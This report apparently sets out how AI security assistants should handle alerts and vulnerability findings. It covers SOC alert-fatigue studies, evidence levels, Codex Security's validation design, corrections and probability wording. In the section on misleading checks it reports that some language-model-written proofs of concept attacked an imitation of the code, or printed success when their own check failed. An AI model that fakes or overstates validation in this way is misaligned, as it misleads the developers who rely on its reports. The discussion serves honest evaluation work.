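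Together with the interviews about rules, this suggests that SOCs cut their alerts until they can cope and then report, truthfully, that false positives are not a major problem. They would then miss attacks that the discarded rules would have caught. None of these interview studies measured missed attacks, so this is a guess, but it would reconcile their results. A lack of complaints about an assistant is likewise weak evidence that its alerts are good, because people may have stopped reading them or filtered them out.

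### Do false alarms make people miss attacks?

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to a warning system after it has given false warnings. In computer security, the usual example is the theft of card data from the American retailer Target in 2013. Target's new software detected the attackers' malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alarm to the main SOC in Minneapolis, which did nothing. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. Kokulu and colleagues describe the same incident but say the reasons for the inaction are unknown, so the Target case is poor evidence for the cry-wolf effect.

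Laboratory experiments outside security provide better evidence. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) summarises several of them. When experimenters told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time, people obeyed it about that often. When people could not check whether an alarm was right, they tended to either obey every alarm or ignore them all.

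Layman and Roden then tested the effect on a security task. They recruited 52 volunteers at a university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed the results of 51. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", where someone appears to log in from two cities too far apart for the time between the logins. Such an alarm can be false if the person was using a service that hides their location. Half the alarms were false for one group, which is about the limit of tolerance that Axelsson cited, and 86% were false for the other. The volunteers did not know the rate and got no feedback.

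| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms escalated (mean) | 78% | 69% |
| True alarms escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were true (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All judgments correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

The fall in precision from 80% to 33% is about what one would expect if false alarms had no effect on judgment, although the paper treats it as a decline in the analysts' performance. The averages imply that people in the first group escalated 78% of true alarms and about 28% of false ones. Someone who escalated at the same rates in the second group, which had 7 true alarms and 43 false ones, would escalate about 5.5 true alarms and 12 false ones, giving a precision of 31%. By the same calculation, the second group was slightly better at dismissing false alarms.

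The effect on time is more convincing. Both groups judged the same number of alarms, but the group with more false alarms took about 40% longer, perhaps because its members felt they had to check more carefully or saw too few true alarms to learn to recognise them.

The experiment found no significant difference in the share of true alarms caught. This does not rule out a moderate effect, because the mean was nine points lower in the second group and each person in that group saw only seven true alarms. The experiment also lasted less than an hour, so it provides little evidence about fatigue that builds up over months.

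Its false alarm rates were also low for a SOC. Layman and Roden mention a study of phishing emails by Sawyer and Hancock in which people did get worse at spotting malicious messages, but only when 99% of the messages were harmless. In another experiment, by Dutt and colleagues, people who had practised on a set with 52% real threats later caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms than those whose practice set had 12%. So analysts may struggle partly because they rarely see real threats.

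By contrast, Roden, Layman and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance*, suggest that analysts become comfortable with many false alarms and learn from them what normal activity looks like. They base this belief partly on personal experience. None of the studies described here followed working analysts for months to see whether they missed more attacks as false alarms mounted up.

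### Right answers without the right reasons

In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) studied how well SOC analysts judge the alarms they do look at. They gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from its records. The analysts had 30 minutes to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and to write down why, using their normal tools without AI.

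The analysts got 60 of the 72 decisions right (83%), but correctly explained only 22 of those 60. Four of the six cases were false alarms, so an analyst who called every case a false alarm would still have scored 67%. On the two real threats, the analysts were right in 19 of 24 decisions.

The analysts' explanations depended heavily on whether one clear fact settled the case. In one case, a scheduled network scan had set off the alarms. All 12 analysts recognised it as harmless, and eight explained why, because the SOC's equipment database identified the scanner. In another, the firewall was configured to allow unusual traffic from software developers. Eleven analysts judged this case correctly, but only one gave the correct reason. Some confirmed afterwards that the traffic had just felt normal.

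Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly everything they asked for was in the logs or the equipment database, and they had not found it in time. An assistant could help a great deal by putting the decisive fact first. Neither an analyst's experience nor their confidence was a good guide to the quality of their explanations.

The researchers marked strictly. They rejected the explanation that the security software had recognised a tool as malicious because, although true, it would fit almost any alarm. They admit that some analysts may have known the reason but expressed it badly. Even so, an analyst's agreement with an assistant should count only as weak evidence that the assistant's reasoning is right.

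### Sorting alerts by more than severity

If analysts can't look at every alert, the order in which they see them matters. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on using AI to screen alerts, defines screening as filtering, prioritising and correlating alerts and adding context to them. Much simpler methods than AI can already do some of this.

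Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, compared ways of ranking alerts on eight datasets. They scored each method by roughly the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than random order. Ranking by severity label alone scored 0.72 on average and was inconsistent across datasets. Combining severity with four other signals scored 0.92. Those signals were how many alerts a machine had produced recently, how many different kinds, how rare those kinds were, and whether they recurred on a regular schedule, as alerts from harmless automated tasks often do.

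The hacked database server in Illinois would have stood out on the first of these counts. Yang and colleagues also found that all three attacks they could examine this way produced unusually rare combinations of alerts.

These results show that a severity label leaves out much of the available information, but they do not show that better ranking reduces fatigue. Uetz and colleagues did not test any analysts, and their data came from four test networks and one company network with a simulated attack. Yang and colleagues point out that attacks make up a much larger share of the activity in such datasets than in a real SOC. SOCs that have adopted this kind of ranking report big improvements, such as a rise in the share of true positives from 7% to 33%, or 80% fewer alerts, but Uetz and colleagues call these reports anecdotal. A fall in alerts also does not show how many attacks the SOC now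 misses.

### Analysts who work with language models

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes how two PhD students spent 14 months as analysts in a university SOC and built an AI assistant for it. The assistant reads an alert, looks up information in the SOC's systems and drafts a report in the format the analysts already use. It can read data but not change anything. In the last four months, other analysts could choose whether to use it, and they reused its output in more than 90% of cases.

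The researchers believe the analysts used the assistant because its work was easy to check. During the trial, the researchers added screenshots of the pages the assistant had consulted and changed the report's layout at the analysts' request. They report that adoption rose as a result, but they had no control group, and the analysts were also getting used to the tool. The estimate that the assistant saved its heaviest users 30–50% of their time on each ticket relies on those users' memory of how long the work took before.

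One would expect a reuse figure above 90% from an excellent assistant, but also from one that people trusted too much, particularly when most alerts are harmless. The figure therefore does not show that the assistant was accurate.

For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations, all with some experience of language models. As they delegated more to the models, their concern shifted from false positives to attacks they might miss by relying on a model too much. Most wanted help with reports and other routine work but rejected the models for detecting attacks and analysing incidents. The interviewers asked everyone to assess over-reliance as one of five risks, which may explain some of the emphasis on it. The interviews also began in January 2025, so some opinions about what models can do are probably out of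 date.

Analysts' use of language models in practice fits this caution. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with understanding technical data and with wording, and they made the decisions themselves. Banstola and colleagues also cite a study by Kramer and colleagues that compared summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that a model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while summaries that people wrote with a model's help could save effort and were easier to read.

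### What this means for an assistant

The best-supported requirement is that an assistant should learn about the organisation before it raises alarms, including its planned tests, the equipment that scans its network, and the risks its owners have accepted. Analysts say this in interviews, and the count in Illinois shows how many alerts such knowledge could remove, at least at one site.

An assistant should also give its reasons and evidence in a form the analyst can check quickly. Support for this is fairly strong because interviews, the alarm experiments and the university trial all favour it, but nobody has tested it in a SOC with a control group.

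The assistant's designers should account for the harm each unnecessary alert does. There is experimental evidence that a higher share of false alarms slows people down, and interview evidence that SOCs switch off noisy rules. The claim that false alarms make trained analysts overlook attacks is plausible but weakly supported. The research also gives no general limit on the share of false alarms people will tolerate. SOCs accept more noise when a threat is serious or new.

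Moderate evidence supports grouping related alerts and ranking them by several signals, as long as the analyst can still open the individual events. When analysts dismiss an alert, the assistant should record whether it was a false alarm, a harmless event or a failed attack, because each calls for a different correction. Whoever runs the assistant should also look for attacks it missed, even if nobody complains. In Illinois, four of the 11 successful attacks came to light in some other way.

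## Checking a suspicion and saying what was not checked

An assistant that suspects a flaw can report it at once or check it first. Reporting it at once leaves the checking to the reader. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026) estimate in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* that a developer needs between one and eight hours to assess a single vulnerability report. Valsorda, who used to lead the security team of the programming language Go, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026) that the bottleneck is now working out which possible issues are real. Anthropic makes the same argument.

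Checking can greatly reduce the number of findings to report. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Some of the dropped findings may have been real but trivial or duplicated, so the ratio of reports to raw findings is not an error rate.

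### Four checks and what they cost

The assistant should first find out whether the code misbehaves. Rereading it takes minutes and catches simple mistakes, such as overlooking a safeguard a few lines further down. Reading is less reliable for judging whether a safeguard works. OpenAI's *Why Codex Security Doesn’t Include a SAST Report* (2026) gives the example of a program that checks a web address against a list of allowed patterns and then decodes it, turning escaped characters back into ordinary ones. The address the program uses may therefore differ from the one it checked. The upload code from the invented case could fail in the same way if it rejected names containing "../" but decoded them later.

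Running the code answers such questions, but someone has to set it up first. For *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers spent more than 600 hours building 62 isolated test environments and about 121 hours validating about 2,900 proofs of concept. (A proof of concept, like a reproducer, triggers a flaw to show that it exists.) Each environment took about ten hours on average, and each test about two and a half minutes. Agents can now do some of the setup, and a company can reuse one test copy of its service for every later finding.

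The assistant next checks whether an outsider's input can reach the flaw. It follows the data from where outsiders can supply it, such as an upload form, to the risky operation, and notes each safeguard on the way. This identifies flaws that outsiders can't reach because they are in code that nothing calls or in functions that only receive values the program itself produced. The check takes more reading and sometimes requires settings that are not in the code. For the crafted file name, the assistant would have to show that the name inside the archive arrives unchanged and that the service doesn't rename files before writing them.

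If the project has a written threat model, comparing the finding with it takes minutes. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source projects such as Kubernetes, suggests giving both texts to a language model and asking which parts of the threat model, if any, the flaw compromises. This catches findings in which the attacker already has the power the flaw would give them. CNCF's example is software that only someone with full control of the machine can use. Aniszczyk and colleagues also include findings that depend on a configuration users are advised never to choose.

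If there is no written threat model, the assistant can draft one from the code, but it is then judging the finding by rules it has guessed. *Antiproof* (2026) describes a system that works this way and leaves improving the accuracy of these drafts to future work.

Finally, the assistant should find out whether the flaw is already known or fixed. Searching the public issue tracker, the documentation and the latest version takes little effort, so it often makes sense to do this before building anything. The search catches duplicates, which are common because, as Aniszczyk and colleagues point out, many people now run the same tools on the same code at the same time. However, the assistant can't search other people's private reports, so it can truthfully write "no public report found" but can't claim that the flaw is new.

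### Five evidence levels

Security tools use words such as "validated" and "confirmed" for very different amounts of checking. The scale proposed below ties the wording of a finding to the checking somebody has done.

| Evidence level | What somebody has done | Wording for the crafted file name |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected from reading | Read the code around the suspected flaw | "This code may write files outside the upload folder. I have not followed the input or run anything." |
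| Traced | Followed the input from a named entry point, through every safeguard, to the risky operation | "From reading the code, a file name in an uploaded archive reaches the write step without an adequate check. I have not run it." |
| Reproduced | Ran the project's own code and saw the misbehaviour | "In a test of version 4.2, the unpacking function wrote a file outside the upload folder." |
| Demonstrated in realistic conditions | Got the same result through an interface and an account that an attacker could have, on a copy set up like the live service | "On a copy with the live settings, an ordinary customer account wrote a file outside the folder by uploading an archive." |
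| Accepted by the owner | The people responsible for the software agreed that it is a vulnerability | "The upload team accepted this as a vulnerability on 3 December." |

At the two levels based on reading, the assistant describes the code. At "reproduced" and above, it states in the past tense what happened, and gives the version and setup so that somebody else can repeat the test.

An evidence level is not a probability, since a trace through ten simple lines may deserve more trust than a test in a doubtful setup. Putting a number on the remaining uncertainty is a separate problem. Acceptance by the owner also differs in kind from the other levels, because owners sometimes accept a flaw after only reading about it and may reject one that the assistant has demonstrated. A finding should therefore keep its technical level next to the owner's answer, as in "reproduced; the owner has not replied".

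The word "confirmed" should appear only with the owner's acceptance or a stated test, for example "confirmed by uploading an archive to a copy of version 4.2". On its own, it suggests that the reader can stop checking, even when only the AI has checked, as in curl's May scan. The workflow in OpenAI's *Triage a backlog* has the same problem. It gives the verdict "confirmed" when the code shows a reachable path across a security boundary, although the workflow runs nothing. On the scale above, that is "traced". OpenAI explains this clearly and wants a person to accept the finding before anyone starts a fix, but people who see only the verdict copied into a ticket won't have that explanation.

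A finding can be worth reporting without reaching a high level. *Ulysses* (2026) estimates from a sample that roughly half of the published advisories it considered lacked a proof of exploit, so a missing proof is weak evidence that a flaw is false. The audience also matters. CNCF warns outside reporters that maintainers will give low priority to reports without a working proof of concept, but a company's own developers may well want to hear about a traced flaw in an internet-facing service.

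### How a check can mislead

A proof of concept can succeed without touching the software it is supposed to test. *PoC-Gym* (2026), a study of proofs written by language models, describes cases in which the model imitated the vulnerable code and attacked the imitation. One proof printed a success message even when its own check had failed. CNCF has seen similar proofs in reports to maintainers and considers them a hint that the real application is not vulnerable, presumably because a model that could attack the application would have less need to imitate it. In the upload case, a script that unpacks an archive unsafely does not show that the application does the same.

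Public collections have the same problem. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that reviewers at VulnCheck have accepted about 45% of this year's new proof-of-concept repositories on GitHub, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. The rejected repositories most often contained no exploit, and AI-written fakes were the next most common kind. Private reports to maintainers may be better or worse. An assistant that finds a "proof of concept" online has learned little until it has run the code, which it should do only in isolation because some of these repositories are malicious.

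Tests can also create conditions that no real user could. A test harness is code that feeds inputs to one part of a program to test that part alone. If the harness passes a crafted file name straight to the unpacking function, it skips anything the service does to names beforehand, so the file may land outside the folder in the test but never in the service. Such a result counts as "reproduced" but not as "demonstrated in realistic conditions".

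A harness can also make flawed code look safe. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a harness for a driver and limits one input to its normal range, 0 to 16, although an attacker could send a negative number and trigger the error. An analysis program then correctly concludes that the error cannot occur in the harness, even though it can occur in the driver. *Antiproof* adds that some systems are hard to imitate, such as those that depend on special hardware or another company's login service, and that a poor imitation can cause either a false alarm or a missed flaw.

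A test can't show whether a behaviour is intended. If a backup tool is documented as restoring files anywhere on the disk, a test of that "flaw" will succeed every time. Only the documentation or the threat model can show that it isn't a flaw, as curl's documentation did in May.

The checker may also share the finder's mistake. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that the report under review can bias a language model judging it, and that invented details are hard to spot without going back to the code. The paper's system reconstructs the path from the attacker's input and runs a test where it can. OpenAI says it does not start its own tool from another scanner's findings for a related reason. Such findings contain assumptions about which safeguards work, and, according to OpenAI, an agent that inherits those assumptions tends to confirm or dismiss the findings instead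 of investigating.

One remedy is to give the checker the claim but not the argument for it, and to let something other than a language model decide whether the test succeeded. In the upload case, the test archive could contain a harmless file with a random name, and a simple script could look for that file outside the folder. This protects against a model that wrongly concludes the test succeeded, but not against a test copy with the wrong settings.

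### Codex Security as a worked design

OpenAI's Codex Security combines many of these checks in one product. OpenAI announced it as Aardvark in October 2025 (*Introducing Aardvark*) and renamed it in March 2026. The current help page, *Codex Security*, still describes it as a research preview.

The tool first drafts a threat model from the code, and the customer can read and edit this draft. According to OpenAI's *Improving the threat model*, a useful threat model names the entry points, untrusted inputs, assumptions about logins, sensitive data and the areas the team wants reviewed first. OpenAI's sample is a few sentences about a service that accepts file uploads. Customers who find the results off-target should edit the threat model first. For the invented upload service, adding a sentence about who may upload archives would supply the fact the assistant lacks.

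The tool then searches for possible flaws and tries to reproduce them in an isolated container, a temporary environment that it discards afterwards. It keeps the commands, the output and a record of success or failure as evidence. According to OpenAI's *FAQ*, a finding that fails to reproduce "remains unvalidated". The tool is right not to mark it false, because an attempt can fail for unrelated reasons, such as a missing database. Some first scans take several hours, and large projects take days. According to OpenAI's *Run a Codex Security scan*, the tool analyses realistic reach, impact and severity after validation, so it can base its rating on the test results.

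Tessl's *validation*, a public copy of OpenAI's instructions for the validation step, requires the model to write down up to five criteria before it starts, which makes it harder to redefine success afterwards. The model should prefer the original software to a reimplementation and use the strongest realistic method available, falling back on reading the code when running it would take too much effort. It must set its confidence from the method and the evidence, "not from how dangerous the bug class sounds". If it can't validate a finding, it must record what it tried and exactly what remains unproven, and it must never imply that it validated something it didn't. The document does not show how often the model follows these instructions.

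When a user changes how critical a finding is, Codex Security can also use the change to refine its threat model for later scans. This makes sense because such corrections often reflect facts about the company that are not in the code. But a team that lowers ratings just to clear its list could cause the tool to underrate real problems.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported that during the beta, false positive rates had fallen by more than 50% across all repositories and the rate of over-reported severity by more than 90%. In one case, repeated scans of the same code produced 84% less noise. These are large improvements, but OpenAI gave no starting rates. A fall of half could mean that false findings went from 4% of the total to 2%, or from 80% to 40%, which would still waste much of the reader's effort.

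The percentages also leave out any flaws that the tool stopped reporting. A scanner can reduce its false positives by not reporting doubtful cases, and its over-reported severity by rating everything lower. OpenAI did not publish figures for missed or underrated flaws, or say who judged the findings. Some of the gain may also have come from the repositories' owners improving their threat models during the beta, so a new customer's first scan might not benefit as much.

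OpenAI has since published absolute counts in *Daybreak* (2026), which reports that by June people had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed and an automatic check had judged more than 500,000 fixed. The 70,000 suggests that many findings were worth acting on, but we can't calculate a rate without the number of findings that people dismissed. For its open-source work with outside security experts, OpenAI counts 858 findings in 41 projects and 263 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 143 (54%). Some of the other patches may still be waiting for an answer.

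### Naming the missing fact

Many findings will stop short of the higher evidence levels because the assistant lacks some fact. It should then name the fact, say what would settle it and say who could find out. For the upload service, it might write:

"A file name inside an archive can point outside the upload folder. I don't know who is allowed to upload archives, but the platform team can see this in the live access rules. If only administrators can upload them, this is probably a bug and not a vulnerability."

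Compare this with a common kind of hedge: "This could potentially allow unauthorised file access under certain conditions. Further investigation is recommended." This is true of a lot of harmless code and would fit almost any finding. It protects the assistant from ever being wrong, but it doesn't help the reader choose between findings or know what to investigate.

OpenAI's backlog workflow has a verdict called "needs_review" for findings that the code alone cannot settle. If running the software could resolve the doubt, the workflow sends the user to the validation step. If the doubt concerns company policy or how the service is set up, somebody has to answer the listed questions before anyone changes the code. OpenAI's validation instructions also require the model to ask about a missing assumption instead of making up the answer.

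An assistant should check what it can before it asks the reader for help. If a five-minute test on a copy of the software it already has would answer the question, it should run the test instead of just reporting uncertainty. It should mention only the gaps that could change what the reader does, because listing twenty unknowns under every finding is as unhelpful as a blanket hedge.

### When the assistant finds nothing

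"No flaws found" can describe a careful review of a whole program or a scan that stopped after three files. The command-line version of Codex Security distinguishes these cases by returning a code to the program that started the scan. According to Socket's *@openai/codex-security*, which reproduces the tool's manual, the codes are 0 if the scan finished and met the user's policy, 1 if it found a flaw at or above the user's chosen severity, and 2 if it could not cover everything. An automated release process can therefore distinguish an unfinished scan from a clean one. OpenAI also advises people to read the findings only after checking which areas the scan reviewed and which it put off.

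An assistant that reports a coverage percentage should say what it is a percentage of. CodeRabbit, which makes an AI code reviewer, warns users that 100% coverage of the "known reviewed surface" does not mean the tool has mapped or verified the whole repository.

Even complete coverage does not prove that the code is safe, as Aisle's findings in curl showed. A clean result should therefore state the version, the method and the gaps as well as the area. For the upload service:

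"I found no way to write outside the upload folder in version 4.3. I read all the code that receives and unpacks archives and ran 12 crafted archives against a local copy. I did not review the third-party library that opens the archives or the live server's settings."

A reader can see from this that the library is the obvious place to look next.

### Withdrawing or revising a finding

An assistant that keeps checking will sometimes find that it was wrong. It should put the correction where the original finding appeared, under the same identifier, and leave the original text readable. The correction should state which claim has changed and why, and whether the reader needs to undo anything. Suppose the assistant had only traced the upload flaw and later discovered a step it had missed:

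"I am withdrawing my finding of 3 December about archive uploads. A separate program renames every file before the service writes it, so a crafted name has no effect. I confirmed this by uploading a test archive to a copy of version 4.2. If you switched off uploads because of my finding, you can switch them back on."

The reason for closing a finding matters because the claim may have been false, the flaw may duplicate another, or somebody may have fixed it. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened from a catch-all label, such as "withdrawn" in Anthropic's public ledger. A lower severity rating is a revision, not a withdrawal, because the flaw is still there.

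Corrections to a finding often don't reach copies of it. Codex Security can publish its findings to Linear, a program teams use to track work. If a user publishes the same scan again, the tool creates a second set of entries and leaves the first unchanged. A developer working from an old entry could spend a day on a finding the assistant has already revised.

A finding has not been withdrawn just because it is missing from the next scan. When Codex Security compares two scans, it does not count a missing finding as resolved if the later scan was incomplete or did not cover the same area. Even a full rescan is fairly weak evidence that a flaw is gone, because a language model may miss a flaw it found before. Rerunning the proof of concept, if one exists, is better. OpenAI similarly recommends checking after a fix that the original flaw no longer reproduces and that legitimate uses still work.

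People's corrections can go out of date too. In Codex Security, a user who marks a finding as a false positive can give a reason, such as that the code already checks permissions. Later scans dismiss the finding only while that reason holds, which is safer than dismissing it permanently. If the company dismisses the upload finding because only administrators can upload archives, the finding should come back when the company opens uploads to customers.

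## Stating how likely a finding is to be real

Checks rarely settle everything about a finding, so the assistant has to say how likely whatever they leave unsettled is to be true. "This is a vulnerability" usually combines several claims, and the assistant has to estimate the probability of each to work out how likely they are to all be true.

### Three likely steps and an unlikely whole

Suppose the assistant has read the code that handles the crafted file name but has not run anything. It gives an 85% chance that the code uses the name without an adequate check. If so, it gives a 60% chance that names in uploaded archives reach this code, so that the code writes a file outside the folder. If both are true, it gives a 70% chance that the write crosses a security boundary, giving someone a power the company did not intend them to have.

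With *A* for the missing check, *B* for uploads reaching the code, *C* for the crossed boundary and a vertical bar for "given",

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*) × P(*C* | *A* and *B*) = 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.36.

| Claim | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The code uses the file name without an adequate check | 0.85 | 85% |
| An uploaded archive can make the service write outside the folder | 0.85 × 0.6 | 51% |
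| Somebody can use this to do what the company forbids | 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.7 | 36% |

The finding is probably not a vulnerability, even though each step is more likely than not to hold. An assistant that wrote "85% confident" under the heading "Path traversal vulnerability" would be reporting more than double the true probability, even though 85% is its honest opinion about the code. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman wrote in 1974 that people tend to overestimate the probability that every step in a chain like this one holds, so readers are unlikely to correct the mistake on their own.

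In curl's November batch, 91% of the reports identified a real problem, and the maintainers accepted about 12% of those as vulnerabilities. By the same calculation, they accepted about 11% of all the reports as vulnerabilities (0.91 × 0.12 ≈ 0.11).

The assistant should estimate the probability of each step assuming that the earlier steps are true. For example, the developers may have left out the check because only the program's own files reach that function, in which case a missing check makes it less likely that uploads get there. If the assistant ignored this connection, it might put the chance that uploads reach the function at 80% instead of 60%, and multiplying would give 48% instead of 36%.

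The steps must also cover every way the claim could be true. If an import tool offers a second route to the same code, with an independent 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, and the overall probability rises to 43%.

Splitting a claim into too many steps causes a different problem, because small errors compound. Ten steps at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while ten at 95% give 60%, and hardly anyone can tell 90% from 95% by reading code. It is better to use a few steps that can each be settled by a different fact or test, and then compare the combined probability with how similar findings turned out.

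### Redoing the sum after a test

The assistant now uploads a crafted archive to a sandbox, an isolated copy of the service, and a file lands outside the folder. This confirms that the check is missing and that uploads reach the code, so the probability becomes 1 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.7. The 70% doesn't change because it already assumed the other two were true. The finding was probably not a vulnerability before the test, and now it probably is. The remaining doubt is about who is allowed to upload archives, and the platform team's answer can move the probability close to 0 or 1.

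If no file lands outside the folder, the probability should fall, though not to zero. Say the test would fail one time in ten even with the flaw present, because of some fault in the setup. Before the test there was a 51% chance that a file could escape. Bayes' theorem now gives

(0.51 × 0.1) / (0.51 × 0.1 + 0.49) ≈ 0.09,

and multiplying by 0.7 leaves about 7% for the vulnerability. So this test moves the figure from 36% either to 70% or to 7%, which is a good reason to run it before telling anyone. If the setup were so poor that the test would fail half the time anyway, a failure would only reduce the figure to about 24%.

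### What readers make of "likely" and "possible"

Most security reports use words to say how likely a finding is to be real. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the estimate, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour, but a State Department official took the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalled in a 1964 essay that he then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

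Experiments have since found a similar spread among ordinary readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed volunteers sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, which uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%. The volunteers' estimates were generally much closer to 50%, even when they could look up the official definitions. Their estimates moved closer to the intended meaning when the numerical range was printed next to the word, and a later study by Budescu and colleagues in 24 countries found the same pattern. The size of the error may differ for developers reading about code rather than climate. Still, there is no obvious reason to expect developers to agree on what "likely" means, since Kent's colleagues disagreed about a phrase they had chosen together.

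An organisation can set fixed meanings for its words about likelihood or leave the meanings to each writer. The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018) reproduces a 2005 note to American signals intelligence staff, one of whom had asked whether "possible" and "probable" still meant 20% and 80%. An older style manual had suggested terms for different levels of confidence, but the answer was that reporters should now choose terms they were comfortable with and could defend if asked. That helps the writer more than the reader, because only the writer knows what was meant.

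US intelligence agencies now have a common scale for expressing likelihood. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them, sets it out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive known as ICD 203. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
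| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

On this scale, the crafted file name is "unlikely" to be a vulnerability before the sandbox test and "likely" to be one after the test succeeds. The scale does not include "possible", "may" or "could", which are common in security reports but rule out only a probability of zero.

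A reader who has never seen the table won't know where its bands begin and end. Even official scales differ; in the public warning standard described earlier, "likely" means anything above roughly 50%. An assistant should always put the number beside the word, as in "unlikely to be a vulnerability (about 35%)".

### Likelihood and the strength of the evidence

ICD 203 also separates an analyst's judgment of how likely an event is from the analyst's confidence in the basis for that judgment. So far, this report has used "confidence" to mean the probability that a claim is true. In ICD 203, an analyst's confidence depends on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic.

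The assistant can give two findings the same 36% chance of being real for very different reasons. It may have traced every path through a small program and have one question left about the company's access rules, or it may have skimmed a large program and guessed. An hour of checking would probably change the estimate a lot in the second case.

To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that this is probably a vulnerability" shows why, since a hurried reader will remember "high confidence". But the directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies have drawn the lines inconsistently. A security assistant can avoid the problem by describing the evidence:

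"This is unlikely to be a vulnerability (about 35%). I have read the code but not run it. A test on a copy of the service would show whether a file can be written outside the folder."

This uses the evidence levels from the previous section in place of a confidence level. It explains what causes the uncertainty and what would change it, as the directive requires of analysts. The directive also requires them to explain how a judgment has changed, so when the sandbox test succeeds, the assistant should give both the old and new figures and name the test as the reason.

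Under the directive, analysts also should not avoid difficult judgments "in order to minimize the risk of being wrong", which would rule out calling every finding "possible".

### When a number is too precise

Numbers avoid the ambiguity of words but can make the assistant seem to know more than it does. Multiplying the three inputs for the crafted file name gives 35.7%. If each input could be ten points too high or too low, the product could be anywhere from 23% to 53%, so the decimal place is meaningless and even the difference between 35% and 40% is doubtful.

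An assistant needs a long track record to justify more precise figures, and when it starts work at a company it has no record there. Suppose that findings it rates at 70% really are true 70% of the time. In a batch of 100, chance alone can make the number of true ones as low as 61 or as high as 79. A hundred past findings are therefore too few to tell whether the right figure was 70% or 75%, which takes several hundred.

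Readers can interpret a range such as "25–50%" in at least two ways, although it looks more modest than a single number. It might mean that the assistant expects its estimate to stay in that range after more work, or that it does not want to choose a number. If the range is wide because nobody knows who may upload archives, saying so helps the reader more. Ranges are more useful for a group of findings, as in "I expect 10 to 20 of these 45 to be vulnerabilities", because the reader can later count how many were.

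A scale of words with fixed percentage ranges is a reasonable compromise for findings the assistant has only read about. It commits the assistant to a range that someone can check later, without implying that the assistant can tell 35% from 36%. The record should also keep the exact estimate so that software can sort by it and people can test its calibration. Otherwise, a finding that moved from 44% to 46% would go from "unlikely" to "roughly even chance" and seem to have changed a lot.

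The scale works badly for unlikely flaws that could do severe harm. "Almost no chance" covers both 1% and 5%, a fivefold difference in expected loss. For a flaw that could expose every customer's data, the assistant should give its best numerical estimate, even if rough, and explain how it arrived at it.

### Where a model's confidence comes from

A language model has no built-in measure of how likely a finding is to be real, but there are several ways to get a numerical estimate from it.

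The simplest way to estimate how likely a finding is to be real is to ask the model for a probability. This takes little extra computation, works with every model and gives each finding its own number. However, the model writes "0.8" in the same way as it writes any other text, so the figure may reflect how people usually talk about such flaws as much as the evidence in this case.

An assistant's confidence can also be estimated from token probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and for each one it calculates how likely every possible next token is. If the question is "Is this flaw real?", the probability of the token "yes" can serve as the model's confidence. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that such probabilities matched the model's accuracy well on multiple-choice exam questions, but that later training it to be an assistant made the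 match worse. Averaging token probabilities over a long passage instead measures how predictable the wording is, and a standard piece of insecure code can be very predictable. Some providers also don't reveal these probabilities.

A developer can also run the model many times and count how often it reaches the same verdict. In a study of general question answering, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) found that repeated answers that differed in meaning were a good sign that the model was making things up. They noted that the method can't catch mistakes the model makes consistently. In the upload case, twenty out of twenty runs could agree and still be wrong, because they all overlooked a separate program that renames files or all assumed that strangers may upload.

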